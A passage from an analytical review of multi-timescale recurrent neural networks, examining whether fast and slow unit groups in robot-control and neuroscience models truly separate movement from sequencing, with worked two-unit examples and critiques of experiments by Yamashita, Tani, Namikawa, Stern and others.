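According to the methods section, retraining changed only the 1,200 weights from fast to slow units and the 1,200 from slow to fast units, together about a tenth of the network's weights. The 400 weights among the slow units stayed fixed. Half of the retrained weights lead into the fast group, so retraining changed how it responds to the slow group. The experiment shows that the network can assemble a new sequence without changes to the fast group's internal weights or its links to the body and the camera. But it doesn't show that changing the slow group's activity is enough, because the fast group's response to that activity also changed.

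The stability of the fast patterns is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The fast units control the joints through weights that stayed frozen, and the new sequences contained only familiar movements, so the fast group had to behave much as it did before. A stricter test would have been to retrain only the weights into the slow units and check whether the robot could still learn the new order.

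### Changing the timescale ratio

Yamashita and Tani next varied the slow group's time constant while keeping the fast group's at 5. In the standard network, the slow group's time constant was 14 times the fast group's. They trained five networks at each setting and compared the error that remained after training.

On the original five behaviors, networks with ratios of 1 and 2 had significantly higher error than the standard network. The network with a ratio of 1 was also significantly worse on the new sequences, where the gap appeared to be much larger. Performance was good once the ratio reached about 5. One suggested explanation is that this value reflects the task, since a whole behavior may last about five times as long as one of its movements.

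They also proposed an explanation of how the groups come to divide the work. The network has difficulty at branching points, where its current sensory input doesn't determine the next action. After grasping the cube, for example, the robot may lift it, slide it or pull it, and after a lift it may lift again or go home. A fast unit loses its starting state quickly, so the fast group can learn the movements between branching points but can't choose between branches. Its prediction errors at these points then train the slow group to retain the goal and trigger the right choice. This account fits the finished networks, but Yamashita and Tani did not track the two groups during training to check whether the division arose this way.

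### Two other possible causes

Yamashita and Tani themselves named two features of their design, apart from speed, that may have separated the functions.

One alternative explanation for the separation is the way the researchers supplied the goals. Only the slow units received a starting state that depended on the behavior, and that state was the same for all positions of the cube. This could have made the slow group represent goals, and do so independently of position, whatever its speed. The researchers answered that starting states don't guarantee a hierarchy, because information about movements could still mix into the slow group. They also pointed to a separate study in which training found the starting states, and those for the same behavior ended up close together.

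The other was the lack of a direct connection between the slow group and the input-output units. Sensory signals could reach the slow group only through the fast one, which might have kept rapid changes away from the goal. They compared this to the bottleneck in an earlier network by Paine and Tani.

Their main reply is that the starting states and the missing link were the same at every timescale ratio, yet performance dropped when the speeds were equal. So these two features can't by themselves account for the standard network's good performance.

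That inference is sound for performance, but their conclusion was about separation, and the sweep measured error. They wrote that it was natural to expect the representations to mix and interfere in a network with a ratio of 1, but they did not report what the groups in those networks represented. Error also doesn't show whether a network's functions are separated, because a network can perform well or badly in either case.

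A second difficulty is that shortening the slow group's time constant to reduce the difference in speed also shortens the memory of the only units that received the goal. With τ = 70 and no help from recurrent connections, a slow unit keeps 37% of its starting state after 70 steps, or about ten seconds. At a ratio of 5 it keeps 6%, at a ratio of 2 it keeps 0.06%, and at a ratio of 1 it keeps practically nothing. Recurrent connections can preserve a goal for longer, as they did in Schmidhuber's lower network, but only if training finds suitable weights. The networks with low ratios may therefore have failed because they lost the goal, rather than because their groups ran at similar speeds. A network in which *all* the hidden units had a time constant of 70 would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, because it would have kept the memory and removed the difference in speed.

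The sweep also does not show whether a difference in speed is enough by itself to divide the functions between the groups. A test would keep the ratio at 14 but give the goal to both groups and connect the slow group directly to the input and output. Yamashita and Tani did not train such a network. Their results support the claim that speed matters in this design, where two other features already favored separation.

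### Removing the slow level

In *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011) again varied the time constant, but they also removed the slow units and observed what went wrong.

Their robot moved a cube between three places on a workbench. The experimenter guided the robot's hands and chose the cube's next place each time at random from the other two. The network had to learn the individual moves and also how to switch between them in an apparently random way.

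The model had three levels. The bottom level had 16 small expert networks with a time constant of 2, each able to produce a fragment of movement. The middle level had 30 units with a time constant of 20. It received the sensory input and selected which expert was in control. The higher level had 30 units connected only to the middle level, in both directions. Its time constant was 20, 50 or 100, so the timescale ratio between the higher and middle levels was 1, 2.5 or 5.

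The bottom level is a version of the separate modules that Yamashita and Tani had rejected three years earlier. Namikawa and colleagues trained the experts first and the other two levels afterwards, so the division between fragments of movement and everything above them was built in. The experiment can test only the division between the middle and higher levels. Unlike in the 2008 study, training set the starting states of all three levels for each sequence, which is an improvement because the goal no longer entered through the slowest units alone. The higher level still had no direct connection to the sensory input.

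When the higher level had a time constant of 100, removing it left the network able to produce each single move correctly but much worse at combining different moves, as expected if the two functions were separate. When the time constant was 50 or 20, removing the higher level also damaged the single moves. Namikawa and colleagues concluded that the two functions separate only when the higher level is much slower than the others, and otherwise spread across the whole network.

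This is better evidence for the view than anything in the 2008 experiments, because it compares the functions of the groups directly at different ratios. It also agrees with the earlier finding that a ratio of 5 works and a ratio of about 2 does not. Its main weakness is that it rests on example trajectories from networks chosen because they succeeded perfectly on the robot, with no count of how many networks behaved this way. The simulated robot also ran on the network's own predictions, with no physical cube that it could drop.

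Namikawa and colleagues tested for a dissociation in only one direction. A double dissociation would also require damaging the middle level and finding the ordering of moves intact. That result cannot be observed in this network, because the higher level can affect behavior only through the middle one.

Namikawa and colleagues also measured how the network produces its apparently random choices. The network contains no source of randomness, so it has to rely on chaos, in which two nearly identical states grow further apart. The maximum Lyapunov exponent is the exponential rate at which a tiny difference between states grows, or shrinks if the exponent is negative. They ran the whole network, but for each level they counted only the part of the difference in that level's units. They did this for 100 trained networks at each setting.

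| Time constant of higher level | Whole network | Middle level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0055 (82% positive) | −0.0050 (32%) | −0.0051 (5%) |
| 50 | 0.0037 (97%) | −0.0066 (0%) | −0.0001 (57%) |
| 100 | 0.0025 (99%) | −0.0074 (0%) | 0.0005 (94%) |

When the higher level was as fast as the middle one, the network as a whole was usually chaotic, but neither level was chaotic on its own. When the higher level was five times slower, it was chaotic in 94 of 100 networks, and the middle level was chaotic in none. Namikawa and colleagues took this to mean that the chaos driving the choices had moved into the higher level.

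The sizes of the exponents suggest a less complete separation. Even with a time constant of 100, the exponent of the whole network is more than four times that of the higher level. In a network with purely one-way influence, the exponent of the whole equals the largest exponent among its parts. The extra growth here must therefore come either from the bottom level, which was not measured separately, or from loops that run through more than one level. The slow level has a chaotic tendency of its own, but most of the growth does not come from it alone.

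Results on the physical robot were also mixed. Across 40 networks at each setting, the robot moved the cube without dropping it in 51% of attempts when the higher level's time constant was 20, 75% when it was 50, and 78% when it was 100. Most of the improvement came between 20 and 50, but at 50 the functions had not yet separated according to Namikawa and colleagues' removal test. They suggested that separating the functions helps to keep movements stable, but a slower higher level seems to steady the robot for some other reason as well.

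The role of the slow level also depended on the training data. When Namikawa and colleagues shortened the training sequences, chaos became less likely. In networks without chaos, the higher level often came to rest soon after the robot had replayed what it had learned. A time constant of 100 allowed the slow level to choose moves, but the network also needed long enough training sequences.

### Disturbing the connections between the groups

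If both groups depend on the connections between them, damaging those connections should show what each can do without reliable signals from the other. Yamashita and Tani (2012) ran this kind of experiment in *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, though their purpose was to model the idea that schizophrenia results from faulty communication between brain regions.

The network had 30 fast units with a time constant of 10 and 10 slow units with a time constant of 100. Two more units, connected only to the slow group, held the current goal. The robot had to lift the cube three times when it was on the left, and move it backward and forward three times when it was on the right. An experimenter switched the cube's position without warning. The network compared its predictions for the last 25 steps with what the robot had sensed, and adjusted the two goal units to reduce the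 error. This let the robot detect the change and switch to the other behavior.

After training, Yamashita and Tani added random noise to the weights between the fast and slow groups, in both directions, and ran 30 trials at each noise level. Under mild noise, the robot's behavior looked normal, but the network's prediction error occasionally rose even though nothing in the environment had changed. The network responded by adjusting its goal units, which sometimes switched the goal. Under severe noise, the robot froze in one posture or repeated the same action over and over.

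Some of these results fit the view that the fast group produces movements and the slow group puts them in order. A robot that repeats one action can still perform it but can no longer move on to the next. Yamashita and Tani also judged that the part of the network handling immediate prediction and movement remained largely intact. Freezing fits less well, because a fast group that could produce movements by itself should keep producing them in some order. The rises in prediction error under mild noise also show that the fast group needs accurate signals from the slow group to predict even the next few moments.

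Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019), in *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which Yamashita co-wrote, suggest that disturbing connections with noise may be more biologically realistic than cutting them. But noise makes it harder to tell what a group can do alone. A fast group with noisy connections still receives input from the slow group, and that input may push it into states it would never reach without it. The goal units also react to the errors that the noise causes. Yamashita and Tani traced the freezing and the repetition to this process, in which the network settles into a fixed state or a cycle as the goal units change to reduce the error. Because they did not repeat the test with equal time constants, we can't tell from the results how much the difference in speed protected either group.

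### Letters, words and commands

Language seems well suited to a network with several speeds, because sounds or letters change faster than words, and words change faster than the topic of a sentence. *Interactive natural language acquisition in a multi-modal recurrent neural architecture* (Heinrich and Wermter, 2017) describes an early attempt by Hinoshita and colleagues in 2011. Their network learned sentences from a small grammar one letter at a time, without marks showing where words began. It came to combine letters into words, and words into sentences, at different levels. But each sentence needed its own trained starting state in the slow units, so nobody could test whether the network would produce a sentence it had not learned.

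Heinrich and Wermter later connected such a network to a robot's senses. A teacher guided the robot's arm to pull, push or slide an object, or point at it, and the robot had to describe the scene in words. Four actions, four shapes and four colors made 64 possible scenes. One network took in the joint angles and another the camera image, and each condensed its input into the final state of its slow units. These final states set the starting state of the slow units in a third network, which produced the description one speech sound at a time. The speech network used time constants of 2, 5 and 70, close to those of the robot in 2008.

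The researchers trained 100 systems on half of the scenes and tested them on the other half. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for familiar scenes and 0.28 for new ones. The best system reached 0.64 on new scenes. Most mistakes were a single wrong sound. In a system that generalized well, the starting states of the slow speech units clustered by color, action and shape. The clusters were less clear in a system that generalized badly.

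The slow units of the speech network therefore held the content of the whole sentence. They almost had to, because the design gave the speech network no other source of information about the scene. The same feature made the 2008 experiment difficult to interpret. Heinrich and Wermter also found that the choice of time constants did not seem to matter much for the joint-angle network. They explained that the four arm movements had few parts in common, so there was little for a hierarchy to divide. If so, a difference in speed separates functions only where the task has reusable pieces.

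In *Sensorimotor Input as a Language Generalisation Tool* (Zhong, Peniak and colleagues, 2016), a robot learned to carry out commands such as "lift the ball", made from nine verbs and nine nouns. The command entered through the input layer, which had no direct link to the slow group, so the slow units did not receive the goal directly. When the network was given a pair of words that was not in its training data, the slow units probably had to get the verb through the fast ones. In plots of the principal components, the slow group's activity differed mostly by verb, while the fast group's differed by both verb and noun. The differences between nouns appeared mainly at the start of a movement.

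This looks like the same division as in 2008, with the general action in the slow group and the details in the fast one. It also shows the limits of using closure or decoding alone, because the slow group carries mainly the verb but appears to depend on the fast group to receive it, and the verb can be read from both groups.

Zhong and colleagues found that changing the fast group's time constant barely affected the training error. With 20 slow and 60 fast units, lowering the time constant from 5 to 3 changed the average error from 0.0833 to 0.0837. With 50 slow and 120 fast units, the error was 0.0707 for either time constant. This is consistent with the 2008 sweep, because the slow group's time constant was always 70, so the ratio between the two was at least 14. Above a ratio of about 5, further increases may matter less than the number of units.

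They explain the prominence of the verb mostly by their data, and little by speed. In other networks of the same type, they noted, nouns had a larger effect on the hidden units. In theirs, most of the data were joint angles, which depend mainly on the action. The slow group may have come to represent verbs because verbs explained most of what the network had to predict. A large time constant favors information that stays the same during a sequence, but both the verb and the noun of a command stay the same, so the time constant alone can't determine which of them the slow group will carry.

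## The view that recurrent coupling mixes the groups

A unit's time constant, τ, sets how quickly it follows its input. In a recurrent network, most of that input comes from other units, which change at their own speeds and partly in response to the unit itself. On the third view, when these connections are strong, the feedback affects how fast activity changes more than the time constants do. Speed is then a property of patterns of activity across all the units, so giving one group a τ of 5 and another a τ of 70 does not by itself determine how fast either group changes.

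Much of the evidence comes from computational neuroscience, which studies how neurons that individually retain their input for only tens of milliseconds can together produce activity that lasts for seconds. The review *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (2024) distinguishes the time constant in a model's equations from the timescale that a researcher fits to recorded activity. Connections between neurons can make the fitted timescale very different from the time constant.

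### One fast unit and one slow unit

Two linear units are enough to show the effect. The fast unit, f, has τ = 1 and the slow unit, s, has τ = 10. The algebra is simpler if time runs continuously, which turns the leaky update into a pair of rates of change:

df/dt = −f + a·s

10 · ds/dt = −s + b·f

Here a is the weight from the slow unit to the fast one, b is the weight in the other direction, and there is no external input.

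A mode is a pattern of activity across the units that keeps its shape while it shrinks or grows at a single rate. Two units have two modes, and whatever the network does without input is normally a sum of them. If both units shrink in proportion to e^(−rt), the two equations require that

r² − 1.1r + 0.1(1 − ab) = 0

A mode with rate r lasts 1/r steps, meaning it shrinks to 37% of its size in that time. The weights affect the rates only through their product ab, the strength of the loop from one unit to the other and back.

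Without connections, ab is zero and the modes last 1 and 10 steps, one in each unit. If both weights are 0.949, ab is 0.9 and the modes last 0.92 and 109 steps. Neither matches the slow unit's time constant of 10 steps. The 109-step mode also involves both units, with the fast unit's activity 96% as large as the slow unit's.

The mixing is lopsided, however. In the 0.92-step mode, the slow unit's activity is only about 10% as large as the fast unit's. A recording of the slow unit would therefore contain little fast activity, but a recording of the fast unit could consist mostly of slow activity.

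When coupling runs only from slow to fast, b is zero and there is no loop, so the modes last exactly 1 and 10 steps, however large a is. As in a clockwork network, the slow unit is closed, but its signal still appears in the fast unit. The table shows both units after a push that raises the slow unit by 1, with a weight of 0.949 wherever a connection exists.

| Steps after the push | Unconnected: fast | slow | One-way: fast | slow | Two-way: fast | slow |
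|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

After five steps, the fast unit's activity is about as large as the slow unit's under either kind of coupling, so someone with only the recordings could not tell which unit had the longer time constant. One-way and two-way coupling differ in how long the activity lasts. The time constants still give the network's decay rates when the coupling is one-way, but calculating those rates for two-way coupling also requires the weights.

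A loop can also speed up a network. If one weight is positive and the other negative, a change in the slow unit comes back with the opposite sign and partly cancels itself. With ab = −0.9, the modes last 1.1 and 4.7 steps. With ab = −4, the two rates merge, and both units oscillate with a period of about 14 steps and a decay time of 1.8 steps, even though one unit's time constant is still ten times the other's.

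### A fast unit that behaves like a slow one

A unit can also form a loop with itself. Give a unit with τ = 1 a self-connection of 0.9, and compare it with an unconnected unit with τ = 10, using the step-by-step leaky update:

τ = 1, self-connection 0.9: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

τ = 10, no self-connection: x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t)

Both units keep 90% of their state at every step. They differ only in how strongly they respond to the input, and training can remove that difference by making the second unit's input weight ten times as large. After that, no one could use a recording to tell them apart.

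Connections within a group of many units can have the same effect. If the units excite each other, their shared activity behaves much like a single unit with a positive self-connection. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* describes recurrent excitation as a source of this positive feedback. It also reports that strong connections among inhibitory neurons can produce the slow activity needed for working memory, which makes sense because inhibiting an inhibitory neuron has an excitatory effect on the neurons it targets.

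Training had made some units in Schmidhuber's lower network slow in this way, and the design of Yamashita and Tani's robot network did not prevent the same from happening to its fast group.

### When the fast group settles first

Tikhonov's theorem, published in 1952, supports the second view. If the slow group's state were frozen, the fast group would settle at a value that depends on that state. When the slow group barely moves while the fast group responds to it, one can substitute this value for the fast group's state in the slow group's equation and drop the fast group's equation. The theorem gives conditions under which this shortened system is a good approximation.

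In the version of the theorem given in *Hebbian learning of recurrent connections* (2011), the settled value must vary continuously with the slow state and be isolated from any other solution. The fast group must also return to that value after a disturbance, for every slow state that can occur. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, a set of lecture notes, gives the size of the approximation error. If ε is the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one, the fast group comes within a distance of order ε of its settled value after a few of its own time constants, and stays there as long as that value remains attracting.

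In the two-unit network, a frozen slow unit makes the fast unit settle at f = a·s. Putting this into the second equation gives

10 · ds/dt = −(1 − ab)·s

With ab = 0.9, the shortened equation predicts a mode that lasts 100 steps, compared with an exact value of 109. If the slow unit's time constant is 100, the prediction is 1,000 steps and the exact value is 1,009. A larger timescale ratio makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't remove the loop's effect, since the slow unit in the network is still about ten times slower than its time constant alone would imply.

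The shortened equation contains only the slow state, but it also contains ab, which includes the weight from the fast unit, so a researcher who has only the slow group's weights can't predict its behavior. If ab changes from 0.9 to −0.9, the same slow unit's predicted mode lasts about 5 steps instead of 100. *Multiscale malaria models and their uniform in-time asymptotic analysis* (2023) gives the general form, in which the fast variables' settled value, written as a function of the slow ones, replaces the fast variables in the slow equation. To read the slow group separately, the researcher has to find the fast group's settled response first, and can then follow the slow group without tracking the fast one step by step.

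The conditions may also fail. *Justification of quasi-stationary approximation in models of gene expression* (2019) warns against assuming that a fast subsystem stays near its steady state, since that state may be unstable. A fast group with strong internal connections could oscillate or become chaotic instead of settling. It could also settle too slowly, because its actual speed depends on its connections as well as on the time constant the designer sets. For example, a unit with τ = 1 and a self-connection of 0.9 takes as long to settle as an unconnected unit with τ = 10, so pairing it with a slow unit of τ = 10 leaves no separation between their actual speeds, even though their time constants differ tenfold.

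The theorem is also hard to apply when external input changes quickly. *Hebbian learning of recurrent connections* applies it to a network in which the slow variables are the connection strengths and the fast ones are the neurons' membrane potentials. Each input has to last long enough for the potentials to settle. Input in robotics and speech rarely lasts that long. In the 2008 robot network, the input changed at every step, and the fast group went through a cycle with each repeated movement instead of settling. In such a case, the slow group responds approximately to the fast group's average over the cycle. This average still depends on the fast group's weights, so the slow group cannot be read from its own weights alone.

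### Half the units fast and half slow

A two-unit example can show that mixing is possible, but not how much to expect in a large network. Stern, Istrate and Mazzucato (2023) tested this in an appendix to *A reservoir of timescales emerges in recurrent circuits with heterogeneous neural assemblies*. They gave half the units of a random network a short time constant and the other half a long one, and varied the long one from network to network. They compared how long each unit's activity stayed correlated with its own past. Lengthening the slow half's time constant slowed the whole network in proportion, but the difference between the two halves remained negligible.

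The first part of this result is similar to a finding in *Contrasting the effects of adaptation and synaptic filtering on the timescales* (2018). In that paper's random networks, all units shared a slow synaptic time constant, and the timescale of the activity grew in proportion to it. Time constants therefore affect the speed of a random network as a whole, and in Stern and colleagues' experiment they also affected the units whose own time constants were short.

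A calculation with single units suggests why the difference between the halves disappears. In a large random network, the combined signal from the other units behaves like random noise with the same statistics for every unit. The measured timescale here is the time in which a unit's correlation with its own past falls by half. If the noise were completely unpredictable from one step to the next, units with time constants τ = 1 and τ = 10 would have measured timescales of 0.7 and 6.9 steps. But the noise comes from the network and is slow. If its correlation takes 100 steps to fall to 37%, the measured timescales become 70 and 80 steps. The units still filter their input differently, but a tenfold difference in their time constants produces a difference of only about 14% in their measured timescales.

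Stern and colleagues found that groups coupled in both directions can still run at different speeds. In their main experiments, all units had the same time constant, and each had a self-connection of strength s. When they used two values of s, the group with the stronger self-connections was slower, and the difference in speed grew with the ratio of the two strengths. The difference was largest when the slow group was a small minority. When the input was made of 11 sine waves, the slow group followed the low frequencies more closely and the fast group followed the high ones more closely.

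To see where the slowness comes from, they looked at an extreme case, placing one unit with a self-connection of 5 among 999 units with self-connections of 1. The unit stayed near +5 or −5 for a long time and then switched to the other value at random. The average stay grew very quickly with the self-connection, with its logarithm rising roughly as the square of the self-connection. When they replaced the input from the network with unpredictable noise of the same strength, the stays became shorter by orders of magnitude.

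The slow unit had a distinct speed, but it depended on the other units to stay slow, because it needed a slowly varying input as well as a strong self-connection. If a researcher removed such a group from its network and drove it with another signal, it could run at a quite different speed.

Stern and colleagues think of each unit as an assembly of neurons, with the self-connection representing the assembly's size and the strength of its internal connections. They also simulated networks of up to 10,000 individual neurons. Every neuron had a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds and a synaptic time constant of 5 milliseconds, so the time constants could not account for any of the variation in how long assemblies stayed active, which ranged from 20 milliseconds to 100 seconds. Larger and more strongly connected assemblies stayed active longer.

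### Why some random networks have slow and fast units

A modeler adds self-connections by hand, but loops through other units can have the same effect. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (Zenari, Taffarello et al., 2026) shows when this happens in large random networks whose units all have the same time constant. If the weights are all independent of one another, all units end up with the same measured timescale. The two-unit example helps explain this. A loop's effect depends on the product of the weight out and the weight back. With independent weights, this product is negative as often as positive, so the slowing and the speeding cancel over many loops.

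If the weights in the two directions tend to be similar, their product is positive on average, so part of each unit's activity returns to it with the same sign, as if it had a self-connection. This effective self-connection grows in proportion to the number of connections the unit has, so highly connected units become slow and sparsely connected ones stay fast. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) also names an excess of symmetric connections as a source of long timescales. Symmetry alone slows all units equally, but their speeds differ when they also have different numbers of connections.

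Zenari and colleagues then looked for both features in a wiring map of 1,965 neurons from the visual cortex of a mouse. The number of connections per neuron varied widely. Pairs connected in both directions made up 0.58% of all pairs, about eight times the share expected by chance. A model with this wiring reproduced the broad range of timescales recorded from the neurons and the tendency of neurons with more incoming connections to be slower.

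These results narrow the third view. In a random network, two-way coupling can erase the speed differences that come from time constants. But coupling can also create speed differences, depending on the pattern of the weights, and the resulting slow groups may not be the ones a designer would have picked.

### The reply that random networks are not trained ones

A defender of the second view can object that the networks that control robots are trained and don't have random weights. Training selects weights that help with a task, and those weights may keep the groups' speeds apart. In the 2008 robot network, training appears to have kept the cube's position out of the slow group, which random weights would be unlikely to do. The random networks were also chaotic and mostly ran without input, and Stern and colleagues note that a strong enough input suppresses the chaos completely. Their result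 on time constants may therefore not hold in a network driven by input at every step.

A mixture of time constants can improve performance even when the recurrent weights are random. *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024) tested reservoirs, which keep their random recurrent weights and train only the output layer. Reservoirs with mixed time constants often did better than ones with a single, carefully tuned value, and otherwise did about as well. This shows that a range of time constants can help an output layer that reads all the units, but not that the fast and slow units do different things.

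Trained networks provide more direct support. In *Random Matrix Theory of Sparse Neuronal Networks with Heterogeneous Timescales*, Chotibut, Evnin and Horinouchi (2025) analyzed networks from an earlier study, each with 200 units, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory. The task was to indicate whether two 250-millisecond signals, separated by a pause of the same length, were the same. Training adjusted the weights and each unit's time constant, which could range from 25 to 125 milliseconds. When the earlier researchers added moderate noise during training, the inhibitory units became clearly slower than the excitatory ones. In the fitted distributions, the average time constant was roughly 50 milliseconds for excitatory units and 90 for inhibitory units.

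Chotibut and colleagues then calculated the modes of the trained networks near the states that held the first signal in memory. The modes fell into two clearly visible sets. One followed the time constants of the excitatory units, and the other came from the inhibitory units and lay closer to the point at which a mode stops fading. The assigned speeds of the two groups did show up separately in these running networks.

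This happened, though, because training had reduced almost all the outgoing excitatory weights to near zero. The inhibitory units still influenced the excitatory ones, but the excitatory units had very little influence in return. In terms of the two-unit example, a was large and b was close to zero. Training had turned two-way coupling into nearly one-way coupling. This supports the reply, since a trained network can behave very differently from a random one. But it also agrees with the third view, that the speeds separate when the return path is weak, and it gives no example of groups that keep their speeds under strong two-way coupling.

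### Slow units or slow connections

If training can adjust both the time constants and the weights, it can produce a long memory through either. Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) studied which one it uses in *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum*. Their networks had 500 leaky units, each with a trainable time constant of at least 1. The input was a random sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit per step.

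They used two tasks with an adjustable memory length N. In the parity task, the network had to output at every step whether the last N digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. In the matching task, it had to output whether the current digit matched the one N − 1 steps earlier. Training directly on a given N worked poorly when N was above about 10, so the researchers started at N = 2 and increased N by one each time accuracy reached 98%.

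They did this in two ways. Under the single-head curriculum, the network had one output and had to solve only the current N. Under the multi-head curriculum, it gained a new output for each N and had to keep solving all the earlier versions.

| | Single-head | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|
| Longest parity task solved reliably | N of about 35 | N of at least 100 |
| Longest matching task solved reliably | N of about 90 | N of at least 100 |
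| Trained time constants as N grows | longer and more varied | average falls towards 1 |
| Measured timescales as N grows | longer | longer, levelling off at very large N |
| Units whose removal does more harm (parity, N = 30) | the 20 with the longest time constants | the 20 with the shortest |

Both kinds of network became slower as the task demanded more memory. The single-head networks slowed at least partly by lengthening their time constants. In the multi-head networks, the time constants shrank towards the minimum, so the slowness had to come from the connections. Multi-head networks with every time constant fixed at 1 did as well on the parity task as those that could adjust them. A unit with a time constant of 1 keeps nothing of its own previous state, but a network of such units could hold the last 100 digits well enough to compute their parity.

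This result favors the third view, because a network with no slow units can still have slow activity. But the single-head networks favor the second, because they relied on the units with long time constants. Removing the 4% of units with the longest time constants did much more damage than removing the same number with the shortest. Whether a unit's time constant indicates its role therefore depends on what the network learned to do. Having to hold several memories at once seems to make a network rely more on its connections than on its units' time constants.

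Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did not test groups with different fixed speeds. They fixed the time constants of all units at 2 or 3, and the multi-head networks then performed much worse. One likely reason is that such units blur each new digit with the previous ones. When each digit was presented for k steps, the trained time constants moved towards k, which suggests that these networks used them to keep pace with the input rather than to store it. A network with one group at τ = 1 and another at a long time constant could have done both, and might have behaved differently.

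Their way of separating the two sources of slowness also has a limit. They fitted each unit's autocorrelation with one or two exponential curves. When they used two, they took the steeper as the unit's own time constant and the shallower as the timescale produced by the network. This would fail for the slow unit in the two-unit example, because its activity contains modes of 0.92 and 109 steps, and neither matches its time constant of 10. The method is safer in a network of 500 units, where no single loop has to be strong. The conclusion about the multi-head networks doesn't depend on the method, because their time constants were known directly from training.

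Livi (2026) suggests in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* that, during training, the regular part of the weight updates may pull unusually long timescales back towards the network's typical range, while rare, very large updates push a few of them far out. In this account, a wide range of timescales survives only if these pushes are strong enough and the network can sustain it. In one experiment, gated networks with frozen gates kept a narrow range even when Livi added large random changes to the updates of their slow neurons, whereas a network with one trainable gate per neuron developed a broad range.

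Livi measures how slowly the error signal fades as it travels back through each neuron, not how long the neuron's activity lasts. The theory therefore can't directly explain why the time constants fell in the multi-head networks. It does raise the possibility that training narrows the range of effective timescales even in a network whose time constants are fixed.

### Different speeds from nearly identical time constants

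Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, found a similar gap between time constants and measured timescales in a network made of separate modules. They again used the parity task, starting with one small module that solved N = 2. For each new N, they added a module of 5 to 20 units with its own output and froze the connections of all the earlier modules. Each module received the input sequence and the activity of the module before it, and no connections ran from later modules to earlier ones.

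The trained time constants were small and about the same in every module, but the measured timescales rose steadily along the chain, as did the memory each module needed. Hamidi and colleagues concluded that the network relied on its connections for memory.

These connections did not form loops between modules, so the two-way mixing in the earlier example can't be the cause. Loops inside each module probably contributed. A chain alone can also lengthen the measured timescale, because each module smooths a signal already smoothed by the previous one. For example, suppose twenty linear units with τ = 1 each drive only the next, and the first receives unpredictable noise. No mode has a time constant longer than one step, but the time a unit's autocorrelation takes to halve rises from 0.7 steps in the first unit to about 7 in the last.

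An experiment with frozen weights suggests that the chain matters a good deal. Hamidi and colleagues trained the connections inside the first module, copied them unchanged into every later module, and trained only the connections between modules. With 5 units per module, the network still reached an N of about 15. With 10 units per module, it did as well as a network in which they trained all the connections. When they froze the connections between modules and trained those inside each module, the network failed from N = 3 onwards.

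They describe the time constants as having minimal importance for performance, but when they increased the time constants at random after training, the modular networks lost accuracy sooner than ordinary networks of comparable size. The connections had been trained to work with units of a particular speed, so changing that speed disrupted them, even though the time constants did not supply the memory.

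## Whether wiring or speed does the separating

In their 2008 sweep, Yamashita and Tani varied the groups' speeds but not the wiring between them. Several other experiments changed the wiring without holding the speeds fixed, or changed both.

### A bottleneck, with the speeds left to evolve

Three years earlier, Paine and Tani (2005), in *How hierarchical control self-organizes in artificial adaptive systems*, compared two networks that steered a simulated wheeled robot through a maze. The robot always starts from the same place, and each of the maze's eight goals is at the end of a different series of three left or right turns.

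The bottleneck network has 11 leaky neurons. Five lower neurons receive the distance sensors, and two of these five drive the wheels. Four upper neurons exchange signals with the lower ones only through two bottleneck neurons. This leaves out 40 of the 121 possible connections, so the network has 81 weights. The comparison network also has 81 weights, because it has nine neurons that all connect to each other. In each network, the starting state of two "task neurons" specifies the goal, and all the other neurons start at zero.

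A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best networks in a population with small random changes, set the weights, the starting states and the time constants. The time constants could range from 1 to 70. Over 20 runs of each design, the bottleneck networks reached an average of 5.1 goals, compared with 2.3 for the fully connected networks. The bottleneck networks reached five or more goals in 14 runs, while the fully connected networks did so in 6. Giving the fully connected network 11 neurons made little difference.

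Both designs evolved fast wheel neurons and slow task neurons. In the bottleneck networks, the median time constant was 1 for the wheel neurons, 41 for the bottleneck neurons and 52 for the task neurons. The networks that did badly therefore had a difference in speed, as did those that did well. Paine and Tani concluded that steering and sequencing interfere with each other when the wiring doesn't keep them apart.

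They tested the separation directly in one bottleneck network that had found six goals, and each level could do its own job without live signals from the other. First they set all the weights between the bottleneck neurons and the lower level to zero. The upper level's activity during a right-left-right sequence hardly changed, although evolution could have made it depend on signals from below. Then they fixed the bottleneck neurons at each of 441 combinations of values, which cut the lower level off from the upper one. Depending on the values, the robot turned left, turned right or hit a wall, but the values that led to collisions did not occur in normal running.

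This is good evidence that the bottleneck network was separable, but the comparison with full connection is weaker. Paine and Tani did not look for the two functions inside the fully connected networks, so they inferred the interference there from the number of goals. In both designs, the task neurons also had to preserve the goal for a whole run, which favors the evolution of slow neurons whatever the wiring. The maze never changes, so the upper level can run through its sequence without new information from the sensors. Paine and Tani acknowledged that a more variable environment would require more influence from the lower level.

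In an earlier version, described in *Motor Primitive and Sequence Self-Organization in a Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Network*, Paine and Tani (2004) evolved the lower level first, froze its weights, and then evolved an upper level to command it. The order of training therefore imposed the division. In the 2005 version, both levels evolved together, so the bottleneck was the only imposed boundary.

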